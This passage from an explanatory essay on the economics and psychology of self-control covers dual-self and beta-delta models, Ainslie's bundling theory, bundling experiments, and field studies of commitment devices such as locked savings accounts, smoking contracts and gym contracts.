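| Gul and Pesendorfer | The strongest temptation on the menu, less that of the item chosen | People can feel tempted by things they would not enjoy even in the moment |

### What the models explain about saving

The planner-doer model predicts that compulsory pensions increase total saving. A time-consistent saver whose employer starts paying 100 dollars a month of their wages into a pension can put 100 dollars less into other savings. A person with a planner and a doer has less reason to cut other saving, because the pension saves money without using willpower. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that Chetty and colleagues (2014) confirmed this, and found in Danish data that automatic enrolment neither displaced other saving nor increased debt. But people who ignore their pensions would show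 the same pattern, so the result isn't specific to self-control.

The model also predicts that people will demand a far higher return for waiting than banks charge for loans, because a rule against borrowing keeps them from taking the loans. Many studies have found such high rates, but participants' answers probably also reflect the calculation errors described earlier.

Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree well in advance to save part of their future pay rises. The decision concerns only the future, so present bias has little effect on it. The scheme also avoids any cut in take-home pay, and inertia keeps people in once they join. Benartzi and Thaler estimated that 4.1 million Americans were in some plan with automatic increases by 2011. Since several features of the scheme work at once, its success does not show which model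 of self-control is right.

Fudenberg and Levine explain how people can save sensibly while seeming unable to hold on to cash. With a constant interest rate and the simplest cost of restraint, a person who always has all their wealth at hand saves this share of it each period:

δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.95 a year and γ = 1, they spend 9.5 percent and save the rest, whereas without self-control costs they would spend 5 percent. If they instead keep the money in a bank, where there is nothing to buy, and withdraw cash to spend later at a nightclub, the long-run self withdraws exactly the 5 percent it wants them to spend. The short-run self then spends all of it, so no self-control is needed.

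This arrangement fails when money arrives unexpectedly. In the model, someone at the nightclub spends all of any windfall up to γ times the cash they are carrying and saves most of the rest. With 300 dollars in their pocket and γ = 0.35, they would spend all of a 105-dollar prize that night. If the same money arrived in their bank account, they would spend only a little of it. Benhabib and Bisin likewise cite evidence that people's spending responds much less to large windfalls than to small ones.

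The same reasoning resolves Matthew Rabin's puzzle about risk. Many people turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 105. Rabin showed that if someone did so at every level of wealth below 350,000 dollars, then with 340,000 dollars they should also refuse an even chance of losing 4,000 or gaining 635,670, which hardly anyone would. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, people judge the small bet against their pocket cash and the large one against their wealth. If enjoyment is logarithmic, a person carrying less than 2,100 dollars refuses the small bet, and anyone with more than about 4,026 dollars of wealth accepts the large one.

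Shefrin argues that the evidence since the 1990s favours two-system models over games between successive selves. In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (2025), he objects that the players in such games deliberate quickly and without effort, unlike real people. But Fudenberg and Levine show that the beta-delta model, with a bank added and β = 1/(1 + γ), predicts exactly the same response to unexpected cash as their own dual-self model. Data on windfalls therefore can't distinguish between these versions of the two models.

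The models differ in how definite their predictions are. Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self generally has one best savings plan. In the game between successive selves, saving today is worthwhile only if later selves don't squander the money. The same person might therefore save if they expect to go on saving and spend if they expect to spend, and either expectation would prove correct. Fudenberg and Levine consider this a weakness of the game because it does not always give a single prediction of what a person will do.

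## How could people keep resolutions without outside help?

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks willpower works through people's expectations about their own later choices. In his account, called intertemporal bargaining, a person treats today's choice as evidence of how they will choose later, which puts the whole series of later rewards at stake. Fudenberg and Levine count this dependence on expectations as a weakness of the game between successive selves.

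In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (2012), Ainslie argues that economists' models leave out the familiar experience of thinking carefully about a temptation and still turning it down. The sophisticated player in the game can only take precautions beforehand, while the models with two selves add a special force to restrain the impulse. Ainslie tries to explain resistance using only expected rewards and a hyperbolic discount curve.

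### Four choices at once

The hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day takes 60 units on Saturday rather than wait for 100 on Sunday. Suppose the same choice comes up every three days, and on Saturday the person considers that day's choice together with the next three.

| Occasion | 60 units, valued on Saturday | 100 units a day later, valued on Saturday | Gain from waiting | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
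| Saturday | 60 | 100/2 = 50 | −10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | 60/4 = 15 | 100/5 = 20 | +5 | −5 |
| Friday | 60/7 = 8.6 | 100/8 = 12.5 | +3.9 | −1.1 |
| Monday | 60/10 = 6 | 100/11 = 9.1 | +3.1 | +2.0 |

If Saturday's choice is judged alone, waiting is worth 10 less than not waiting. On the later occasions waiting is worth more, because the discount curve is nearly flat at long delays and an extra day reduces a reward's value only slightly. Someone who had to settle all four choices on Saturday would therefore take the 100 every time, even with the same k. Ainslie calls this effect bundling. It depends on the values of separate rewards simply adding up, an assumption he bases on experiments by Kris Kirby and James Mazur.

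### The case for one exception

The person doesn't have to settle all four choices on Saturday. They could take the 60 now and resolve to wait on the other three occasions, which is the plan they like best at that moment.

| Total value on Saturday | Waits on the later three occasions | Takes the 60 on the later three |
|---|---|---|
| Waits on Saturday | 91.6 | 79.6 |
| Takes the 60 on Saturday | 101.6 | 89.6 |

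Taking the 60 today is worth 10 units more than waiting, whatever happens later, but always waiting is worth more than always giving in. The four numbers are ordered like the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if they both cheat than if they both cooperate. Ainslie's players are the person's successive interests, states of motivation that share some goals, such as staying sober in the long run, but not others, such as getting drunk tonight.

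When two people play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, a player who cheats can expect the other to retaliate. A person who breaks a resolution on Saturday cannot punish their Saturday self on Tuesday, and would not want to. But they may conclude from the lapse that they will keep giving in. Holding out on Tuesday would then protect nothing, so they give in again.

Suppose the person thinks they will wait on each later occasion with probability p if they wait today, and with probability q if they don't. The later gains add up to 12.0 units, so waiting today is worthwhile if

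(p − q) × 12.0 > 10

A lapse would have to cut the chance of waiting by more than 83 percentage points. If the person has ten occasions in mind instead of four, the later gains come to 22.9, and a cut of 44 points is enough. The more later occasions they think depend on today's choice, the less a lapse has to reduce the chance of waiting.

Ainslie illustrates the role of p and q with a thought experiment he credits to John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day whatever she does now. Turning down this cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead says she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. In both cases p equals q, and she has a reason to abstain only if her future smoking is in doubt.

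### Is the hyperbolic curve necessary?

Bundling never reverses an exponential discounter's choice, because someone who prefers the smaller reward on one occasion prefers it on all of them. Ainslie says that the beta-delta model predicts the bundling effect so weakly that it almost contradicts the effect, but whether this is true depends on δ.

With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the person also loses 10 units by waiting on Saturday, since 100 units on Sunday count as 50. But on each later occasion both rewards are in the future, so waiting gains 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 20. Two occasions are enough to make waiting the better policy, compared with four under the hyperbola.

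Ainslie's example uses δ = 0.794 per unit of delay. With δ = 0.794 a day and β = 0.5, waiting on Saturday loses 20.3 units, and the later occasions together gain at most 9.7, however many there are, so bundling fails. But this person discounts so steeply that a reward ten days away has lost nine tenths of its value even before β applies. In the 60-or-100 example, a long enough series makes waiting worthwhile whenever δ is above about 0.84 a day. Laibson and colleagues estimated a δ of 0.99 a year from American households, which is far above that limit when converted to a daily rate. Ainslie allows in a footnote that a beta-delta chooser who was already patient about the long run could treat a present choice as a test case.

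He also argues that a beta-delta model with a δ near 1 assumes the patience it ought to explain. Infants and animals discount steeply, so he thinks adults must learn their financial patience. Under hyperbolic discounting, the present value of later gains falls roughly in inverse proportion to their delay, so their sum grows without limit. A long enough series of gains therefore eventually outweighs today's temptation whatever the value of k, even for a very impatient person.

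This gives the hyperbola an advantage in explaining how patience could develop, but it also makes Ainslie's theory rely on the flat far end of the curve, where the pull towards middling answers most distorts people's choices about money. The animal experiments are better evidence here, since pigeons and rats don't do calculations about money.

### Excuses and bright lines

A choice sets a precedent for later ones only if the person can't treat it as an exception. An alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve has no bearing on the rest of the year. But they could reason the same way about their birthday, a friend's birthday, or Saturdays. Ainslie sees rationalization as a search for a reason why today doesn't count, and points out that people would have no motive to rationalize if they didn't treat their choices as precedents.

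Some rules are easier to keep than others. Ainslie uses the term "bright line" for a boundary so clear that nobody can cross it gradually, such as the one between some drinking and none. Dieters and spendthrifts have no such line, because they must eat and spend something, and no particular limit stands out. He cites studies in which most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics stopped drinking, while only 5 percent of overweight dieters kept weight off for long. But dieters also grow hungrier as they lose weight, so this is weak evidence that bright lines explain the difference.

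A rule with a lot at stake can also collapse after one lapse. In *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (2013), Ainslie describes an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank punch without being able to tell whether it contained alcohol. Believing that they had drunk alcohol made them crave more, but the alcohol itself did not. On his reading, a slip destroys the person's expectation of staying sober, and so their reason to hold out. He thinks this is why groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous tell members to resolve to stay sober one day at a time, since a small promise is easier to believe after many broken ones.

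People can limit the damage from lapses by no longer trying to resist temptation in one kind of situation. A smoker who decides "I have to smoke after a meal" no longer has to count those cigarettes as failures, and so keeps some faith in their other rules. Other people become too strict. If they are unsure whether they will later judge a borderline choice to be a lapse, they have reason to avoid anything close to it, and may come to see any failure to do so as a lapse in itself.

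### Judging one's own strength from past conduct

Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) develops an economic model of this process. A personal rule is a promise to oneself, such as a monthly savings target or a resolution to smoke only after meals. The paper cites a survey in which 37 percent of respondents set themselves a detailed budget, with no outside enforcement, and 45 percent of those said their spending would otherwise "rise a great deal".

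Their model adds two assumptions to a form of beta-delta discounting: people don't know how strong their will is, and afterwards they can't accurately recall how strong a craving felt. They can usually remember what they did, so they judge the strength of their will from that.

The model covers two days. Each morning the person either indulges at once or tries to abstain, and if they try, a craving follows in the afternoon. The numbers here are only an illustration:

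- Indulging in the morning is worth 4 units, but feels like 8 because it is immediate.
- Abstaining all day brings 14 units of later benefit, and the craving costs 4.
- Trying and then giving up in the afternoon brings 6.
- In the moment, the craving feels like 5 to a strong-willed person (β = 0.8) and like 9 to a weak-willed one (β = 0.44).

On the second afternoon, holding out brings 14 − 6 = 8 more than giving up, so a strong-willed person holds out and a weak-willed person gives up. On the second morning, someone who believes they are strong-willed with probability r therefore expects 10r + 6(1 − r) from trying. They try only if this is more than the 8 they get from not trying, which requires r to be above one half.

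The first afternoon is different because a lapse can damage the person's confidence the next day. A weak-willed person who gives in and remembers it will know they are weak, so they will indulge the next morning and get 4 units instead of the 6 that trying would have brought. If they are certain to remember, holding out is worth 8 + 2 = 10 units to them, which exceeds the 9 units of craving they must endure, so they resist. If they have less than an even chance of remembering, they give in. The example assumes that the person starts out thinking they are probably strong-willed and does not discount between the two days.

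In this model, keeping a record of one's behaviour helps because it makes lapses harder to forget. Confidence also helps a person, even if their willpower stays the same. Someone forced to abstain on the first day, perhaps by strict parents, learns nothing about their own willpower and may be less likely to test it later.

Excuses become plausible when cravings vary from day to day. A person who looks back on a lapse has to decide whether they were weak or the day was unusually hard. If their confidence is low and their excuses are hard to check, they may resist even when indulging would be sensible, because they might later see any indulgence as weakness. Bénabou and Tirole think this could account for miserliness, workaholism and some cases of anorexia. They cite experiments by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson in which about a quarter of participants chose a treat such as a massage or fancy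 wine over a cash prize worth as much or more. These participants explained that they would have spent the cash on something useful, such as rent.

### Evidence of later choices, or a cause of them?

Staying sober today doesn't obviously cause anyone to stay sober tomorrow. The philosopher Michael Bratman raised this objection to Ainslie's earlier work, and Scott-Kakures, in a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, considers it still pressing. Yesterday's abstinence helps a person predict whether they will drink today, but a prediction doesn't seem to give them a reason to choose either way.

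People sometimes act to produce good evidence about themselves, even when the act can't change the facts. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which George Quattrone and Amos Tversky led some participants to believe that tolerating very cold water was a sign of a healthy heart, and others that it was a sign of an unhealthy one. The first group then kept their hands in the water for longer, and the second for less time. This couldn't make their hearts any healthier, so if resolutions worked in the same way, they would rest on a mistake.

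A lapse can affect a person's later choices by changing what they believe about themselves. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person who remembers giving in thinks less of their own willpower, and so doesn't try the next day. This requires the person to be uncertain about their self-control. Someone who knew exactly how strong their present bias was (their β) would learn nothing from a lapse, so it would do no harm of this kind.

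The reply shows how a lapse can cause later ones, but it is less successful as a defence of the person's reasoning. Someone who gave in on Saturday could decide on Tuesday that a new series starts now, and the sums in the first table would still favour waiting. Only their record of giving in makes the new resolution hard to believe. Ainslie's theory explains why people lose heart after a lapse, but it doesn't settle how much a lapse should discourage them.

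### Bundling experiments

Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) ran the best-known test, an experiment on students. They used a computerized auction to find two sums of money for each student, where the student preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum when both were delayed by another ten days. They then offered students the choice between the smaller sum now and the larger one six days later, and told them the same choice would come up again in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days.

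Bénabou and Tirole report that 33 percent of students switched to the larger sum when they knew about the later choices but could make each one freely. Among those also told that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time, 46 percent switched, but the difference was not statistically significant. When students had to make all five choices at once, 84 percent switched. Kirby and Guastello found the same pattern with slices of pizza.

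The results from the group that chose all five at once show that adding up rewards makes people more patient, but not that people can keep a resolution, since nobody in that group could make an exception. The group that heard the suggestion is a closer test of Ainslie's theory, but its result is weaker. Some of the students who switched may have been choosing inconsistently, because the researchers had picked sums close to the point where each student was indifferent.

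In a similar experiment by Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues, students chose between money in one day and more money in ten days, on four occasions two weeks apart. Smokers became more patient both when they made one choice for the whole series and when they heard the suggestion. Non-smokers, who were more patient to begin with, did not change. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, includes four bundling experiments, three of which found an effect. Ainslie and Monterosso also found that rats waited more often for a larger amount of sugar water when one choice determined the next three trials. The effect of adding up rewards therefore doesn't require reflection on one's character.

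People tend to be more patient about large sums than small ones, and a bundle of five payments is a larger sum than one. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, controlled for this by fixing the totals at 500 dollars for the sooner option and 1,000 for the later one, and splitting them into one, three or nine instalments. The 252 adults, who chose between hypothetical payments, were willing to wait longer when there were more instalments. Their waits were close to those predicted by adding up the hyperbolically discounted value of each instalment. Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, found strong support for bundling with real money, using a design that could distinguish it from precommitment and from the effect of larger amounts. *Choice bundling increases valuation of delayed losses* found that bundling had a larger effect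 on how 302 smokers valued delayed losses than on how they valued delayed gains. This matters because the main harms of smoking are delayed.

But knowing that a choice will come back can also weaken self-control. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, Khan and Dhar (2007) offered 80 students a free film rental. Of those who thought this was their only choice, 57.5 percent took an entertaining but forgettable film over a more demanding one, compared with 80 percent of those who expected to choose another film the following week. Khan and Dhar attribute this to people feeling less guilty about a treat now if they expect to choose better next time, and they found that such expectations were too optimistic. In terms of the second table, these students seem to have planned on taking the 60 today and waiting later. Ainslie's theory allows for this, because the students didn't see the first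 film as a test case, but it doesn't predict who will see a choice that way.

People may rarely connect their choices unless prompted. Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, studied decisions about risk, sharing and shopping, and found that 74 percent of participants were best described as judging each choice separately, though none of these choices involved waiting. Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann looked more directly for the kind of self-prediction that Ainslie describes. They had 200 adults do long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. When asked beforehand, participants said the first occasion would do little to change their expectations for the second. Ainslie replies that no one had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their plans as resolutions.

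Almost all this evidence comes from choices about small or imaginary sums. Ashe and Wilson (2020), in *A brief review of choice bundling*, call for tests outside the laboratory, with realistic costs.

### Suppression, resolve and habit

Ainslie has more recently divided self-control into suppression and resolve, and asked whether habit is a third method. Someone using suppression keeps their attention off the tempting option or refuses to reconsider it. This is similar to the self-control that Benhabib and Bisin compare to the Stroop task, and to Holton's advice not to reopen a resolution. Someone using resolve can reconsider freely, because they see more at stake than the present reward. Ainslie thinks suppression always takes effort and can't last long, while resolve takes effort only when the outcome is in doubt.

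Brain research offers some support for suppression as a separate process. When researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in control, people took the sooner reward more often, although they valued the two rewards as before.

For some years the leading theory of effortful restraint was ego depletion, the idea that self-control tires with use like a muscle. Roy Baumeister, Mark Muraven and others found that people who had worked on an unattractive task did worse on an unrelated task that also needed self-control. Economists including Fudenberg and Levine built this idea into their models. But later findings undermined the theory. Muraven reported in 2006 that merely expecting a demanding task has the same effect as doing one, which exhaustion can't explain. Replications that corrected for several sources of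 bias, such as those by Martin Hagger and colleagues in 2016, found a small effect or none. Researchers still dispute some of the methods, but ego depletion now looks like a poor foundation for a theory of self-control. Any remaining effect may be a loss of willingness, as Ainslie suggests.

Ainslie's best example of resolve without effort is Orthodox Jewish smokers, who never smoke on the Sabbath and report that abstaining that day takes little effort. Models in which restraint gets harder as the forgone pleasure grows don't easily explain this, because a cigarette should be as pleasant on Saturday as on Friday. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction between suppression and resolve but argue that cases like these are stable habits formed by earlier resolve that did take effort.

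Ainslie agrees that such behaviour becomes habitual, but he doesn't think repetition alone keeps it going. A runner who stays at home during a storm has an excuse, and the habit survives. If they skip a few days just because they don't feel like running, they may soon lose the habit, even after years of practice. By contrast, someone who always puts on the left shoe first can change the order at any time without losing anything. Ainslie's disagreement with Massin and Gauchot is therefore partly about what counts as resolve and what counts as habit.

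People who score high on self-control questionnaires report having fewer troublesome desires in daily life and deliberately resisting temptation less often. If good self-control were mainly a talent for suppressing desires, we would expect them to resist more often. Their reports could be explained by resolutions so secure that temptation hardly arises, or equally well by habits. But these people may also have always had weaker cravings, or they may avoid places where they would be tempted.

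## Do people bind themselves in advance, and does it work?

A resolution can collapse after one lapse because it depends on the person's belief that they will keep it. Precommitment does not depend on that belief. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz used lines from this episode as the epigraph to his 1956 article.

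Odysseus gains by losing an option because he expects he would otherwise choose it against his present wishes. The economist Thomas Schelling had studied how losing an option can also help in a conflict between opponents. A general who burns the bridge behind his troops, for example, makes his threat to stand and fight believable. Schelling later wrote about people who treat their future self as the opponent, such as someone who puts the alarm clock out of reach of the bed. He described a clinic in Denver where cocaine addicts could write a letter confessing their addiction, which the clinic would mail if they tested positive for the drug. A doctor might address the letter to the medical licensing board.

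Precommitment is the clearest behavioural sign that someone foresees a preference reversal, since people may break a plan because they have learned something new. Someone who pays to remove an option expects either to choose it against their present wishes or, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, to find it unpleasant to resist.

Some devices remove an option, as the ropes did. Others leave it open but attach a penalty, as the letter in Denver did. Deadlines can do either, because some rule out late work and others only penalize it.

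### A savings account that locks

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a locked savings account with a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen, except in emergencies such as illness. The account paid 4 percent interest, the same as an ordinary one. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, and the bank offered the account to 710 of them. Of those, 202 (28 percent) opened one, and most also bought a money box to which only the bank had the key.

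After twelve months, savings had grown by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more among clients assigned to receive an offer of a locked account than in a control group, a difference equal to 81 percent of clients' initial savings. But half the locked accounts held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. The bank had also visited a third group to encourage them to save in their ordinary accounts. The difference in average savings growth between the locked-account group and this third group was not statistically significant, although clients offered the locked account were 5.6 percentage points more likely to increase their savings. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the visit rather than the lock.

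Before the offer, the researchers had asked clients to make two hypothetical choices, between a payment now and one in a month, and between a payment in six months and one in seven. Women who were impatient in the first choice but patient in the second were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though this was significant only at the 10 percent level. The difference for men was 5 points and not significant. Some clients may have wanted to keep money from relatives rather than from themselves. Married women were no more likely than single women to open an account, which is evidence against husbands being the main reason. But many single women in the Philippines live with their extended families, so they may also have had relatives to keep money from.

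### Betting on giving up smoking

People with a locked account can still spend the rest of their money. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a contract aimed at one temptation, smoking. Smokers in the Philippines could deposit money with a bank for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back without interest, and if they failed, it went to charity.

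Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 signed, or 11 percent. The average signer put in about 550 pesos, or 11 dollars, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the period. A year after the start, when nobody had money at stake, the researchers gave everyone in the study a surprise test. Between 9 and 15 percent of the control group passed, depending on how the researchers counted people who missed the test. Smokers offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass.

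The signed contracts can't easily account for all of this difference. An increase of 3.4 points among 781 people means about 27 extra quitters, but only 21 of the 83 signers passed the surprise test. Either the offer helped some smokers who didn't sign, or the estimate, which has a wide margin of error, is somewhat too high. Two of the three researchers disclosed ties to stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online.

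Most signers lost their money, since only 29 of the 83 passed the six-month test. Those who failed had deposited an average of 277 pesos, while those who passed had deposited 1,080. Larger deposits may have strengthened people's resolve, but people who were succeeding also had more reason to keep depositing.

### Workers who chose worse pay

Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) ran a year-long experiment with full-time data-entry workers in India who were paid by output. The workers could choose a daily target that lowered their pay rate if they missed it and earned them only the usual rate if they reached it. A worker who always works as planned has nothing to gain from such a target, yet workers chose one about a third of the time. They produced more when they had the choice. They also worked harder as payday approached, and those whose effort rose most tended to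 gain most from the targets.

Frank Schilbach (2019) offered payments for sobriety to 229 low-income workers in the Indian city of Chennai. The payments reduced daytime drinking and raised savings by about half. He also let participants choose between guaranteed money and money paid only if they were sober. Between 31 and 55 percent chose the money that required sobriety, according to *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019). More than half were willing to give up money for the incentive at least once, so they were not just accepting a free offer.

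### Deadlines and a retracted study

For two decades, the best-known evidence on self-imposed deadlines was a 2002 study by Ariely and Wertenbroch. In one experiment, 60 students had 21 days to proofread three texts. One group had a deadline every week, another chose its own deadlines, and a third had a single deadline at the end. The published results suggested that people knowingly set themselves costly deadlines, that these helped, and that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else helped more.

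*Psychological Science* retracted the article on September 2, 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*). Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson of the blog Data Colada had found in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) that 18 of the 20 students with only a final deadline made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three texts as another student. The effect of deadlines was also larger, in standardised terms, than the difference in height between men and women. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026) showed that someone had altered 13 of 49 grades in the article's other main experiment, and that 12 of the changes favoured the hypothesis. Wertenbroch, who never had the data, called the evidence of tampering convincing and asked for the retraction. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged serious anomalies and wrote that he could not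 answer the questions they raised from his records.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants, who earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost 2 dollars for each day they were late. For each text, about nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines did so. The deadlines had a negligible effect on errors found, lateness and pay. Many participants in every group did not hand in some or all of the work.

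Deadlines have even made things worse. In *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) offered students 95 dollars to study for 75 hours in a particular place over five weeks. Weekly targets did not reduce procrastination, and only about 40 percent of the students who had to meet them succeeded, compared with more than 60 percent of those who could spread the hours as they liked. In an earlier experiment by Bisin and Hyndman, participants put the work off until just before the deadline and then found it harder than they had expected.

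### Why few people pay to restrict themselves

There is no large market for commitment devices, although there should be one if present bias is common and people are at least partly aware of it. In 2015 David Laibson suggested that this is because people don't know in advance how hard it will be to keep a commitment on a given day, so they value the freedom to change their minds.

Carrera and colleagues work through a similar argument for gym visits. Suppose each visit brings 8 dollars' worth of later health, and the cost of going is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 dollars, depending on work and the weather. In advance, the person wants to go whenever the cost is below 8 dollars, but with β = 0.8 they expect to go only when it is below 6.40. A contract that forces them to go every time helps in the 16 percent of cases where the cost is between 6.40 and 8 dollars, by 80 cents on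 average. It hurts in the 20 percent of cases where the cost is above 8 dollars, by 1 dollar on average. Per planned visit, the expected gain is 13 cents and the expected loss is 20 cents, so they don't want the contract.

The table repeats this calculation for other values of β. It also shows a contract that charges 1 dollar for each missed visit, payable later, and compares both contracts with having none.

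| β the person expects to have | Goes without a contract if the cost is below | Value of being forced to go | Value of a 1-dollar penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.20 dollars | −17 cents | −16 cents |
| 0.8 | 6.40 dollars | −7 cents | −18 cents |
| 0.6 | 4.80 dollars | +31 cents | −29 cents |

Only the person who expects a strong bias wants to be forced to go, and they would pay at most 31 cents for it. Nobody in this example wants the penalty, and the person who expects the strongest bias likes it least because they expect to pay it most often. Greater self-knowledge can therefore make a penalty less attractive. Someone whose β is 0.6 but who thinks it is 0.9 would turn down the forced visits that would help them.

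The uncertainty matters a lot. If going always cost 7 dollars, everyone in the table would want to go, but the people with a β of 0.8 or 0.6 would stay at home, so a binding contract would be worth 1 dollar a visit to them.

Ashraf and colleagues add that a bank may not expect to profit from offering locked accounts if most of its customers are either consistent or naive. They also cite Laibson's suggestion that pension plans and mortgages now provide the commitment that Christmas savings clubs, popular in the United States in the early twentieth century, once did. But people may choose pensions and mortgages for other reasons, so the popularity of these products is weak evidence of demand for commitment.

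### Contracts to go to the gym more, and less

If uncertainty makes commitment unattractive, the high take-up in many experiments needs explaining. Carrera and colleagues suspected that some people sign by mistake. Suppose only 5 percent of people want a contract, but one choice in ten is an error. Then 14 percent will take it, because many more people can accept it by mistake than can refuse it by mistake.

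In one experiment, 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest chose between 80 dollars for certain and 80 dollars only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. For these thresholds, 64, 49 and 32 percent preferred the conditional payment. Participants also chose between 80 dollars for certain and 80 dollars only if they went fewer times than each threshold, and between 27 and 34 percent chose the conditional payment. Nearly half of the people who agreed to go at least a certain number of times also agreed to go fewer times than that.

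Self-control can't explain why someone would want both a contract to go to the gym often and a contract to go rarely. Participants didn't seem to be careless, since 95 percent answered two numeracy questions correctly and only a few failed the attention checks. They didn't mix up the two contracts either, because people who expected to go often thought they were more likely to meet the first and less likely to meet the second. Carrera and colleagues conclude that some people misjudge what such a contract is worth, feel some pressure to accept, or trust that anything researchers offer must be good for them.

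They also measured awareness separately, using the same reasoning as the study of payday borrowers. If someone values a reward at more than they expect to earn from it, the difference is what they would pay for the motivation. Participants valued each extra future visit at $1.78 to $3 on average, so they were somewhat aware of their present bias. But those who valued the motivation more were hardly more likely to take a contract.

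In the later rounds of the experiment, the researchers showed a random half of participants a graph of their past visits and told them that members tended to overestimate how often they would go. This made them more willing to pay for motivation, but it reduced the share who took the contracts to go more often by 8 percentage points. One reason, shown in the table above, is that people who expect to miss more visits also expect to pay more penalties. The same effect would explain why some earlier studies found that people who seemed more time-inconsistent wanted commitment more, while others found the opposite.

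These results make it harder to interpret the experiments in India and the Philippines, which offered people ways to save more, smoke less, type more or drink less, but no contracts to do the reverse. Mistakes are probably less common when people have to put up their own money, as the smokers did. That may partly explain why only 11 percent of them signed, compared with 49 percent for the middle gym contract.

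### Good intentions and lost money

The researchers randomly gave some participants the 12-visit gym contract, whether or not they had wanted it. Among those who had wanted it, the contract led to 3.5 more gym visits over the four weeks. But 35 percent of those who took up a contract missed the target, and others went too little at first and then crowded in visits at the end to avoid losing the money.

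Carrera and colleagues fitted the beta-delta model to participants' forecasts, choices and attendance. They estimated an average β of 0.55, while participants behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. According to the model, and judged by the preferences people hold in advance, those who took the contracts were worse off by an average of $8 for the 8-visit contract, $19 for 12 visits and $11 for 16. These figures leave out what others could gain from the forfeited money. When the researchers included that gain, the contracts brought a small overall benefit, but paying every member a fixed amount per visit raised attendance by the same amount and brought a much larger benefit.

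In *When Commitment Fails* (2018), the economist Anett John describes a savings plan in which low-income clients chose both their instalments and the penalty for missing them. The plan greatly increased average savings, but 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money. People who seemed more aware of their present bias were less likely to sign up, chose larger penalties when they did, and defaulted less often. John suggests that clients who underestimated their bias chose penalties too small to keep them saving.

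For example, suppose depositing 100 pesos today brings 120 pesos' worth of benefit later, and a person believes their β is 0.8 when it is really 0.6. They expect to value the deposit at 0.8 × 120 = 96, slightly less than the 100 pesos they would give up, so they agree to a penalty of 10 pesos if they don't deposit. They expect this to raise the value to 0.8 × 130 = 104. On the day, however, the deposit is worth only 0.6 × 130 = 78 to them, so they keep the 100 pesos and pay the penalty. They would have needed a penalty of at least 47 pesos to make the deposit. Without the contract, they would also have failed to save, but they would not have lost the 10 pesos.

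Whether someone accepts a commitment contract is therefore weak evidence of how well they know themselves. A person who refuses may be consistent, naive, or well aware of their bias but unwilling to risk the penalty. The price people will pay for motivation is a better measure, because errors in both directions tend to cancel out across a group. Take-up is also weak evidence that contracts make people better off, because a contract is most likely to harm someone who chose it knowing they were present-biased but underestimating how much.

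## Why might evolution favour impatience and conflicting motives?

Pigeons restrict their own future choices too. Dasgupta and Maskin summarize experiments that Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green began in 1972. A pigeon pecked one of two keys to choose between a small helping of food soon and a larger one later. It could change its choice before the small helping was due, and many pigeons that had chosen the larger helping switched to the smaller one. A third key removed the chance to switch. Few pigeons pecked it often in the early rounds, but many of those that kept switching eventually pecked it regularly and got the larger helping.

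Animals that collect more food should leave more offspring, so it is odd that natural selection left pigeons with an impatience that reduces how much they collect. It is unclear why the value of a reward should fall so steeply with delay, and also why one animal should have motives that work against each other. These questions need separate answers, because a single agent can discount steeply without inner conflict, and an animal that is both hungry and afraid is in conflict even when no delay is involved.

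### Rewards that may vanish

Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen, but a flock of crows may eat them all first. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that this happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If λ is constant, the berries survive for t days with probability e^(−λt). A bird that values the berries by their calories multiplied by their chance of surviving is an exponential discounter, with a daily discount factor δ = e^(−λ).

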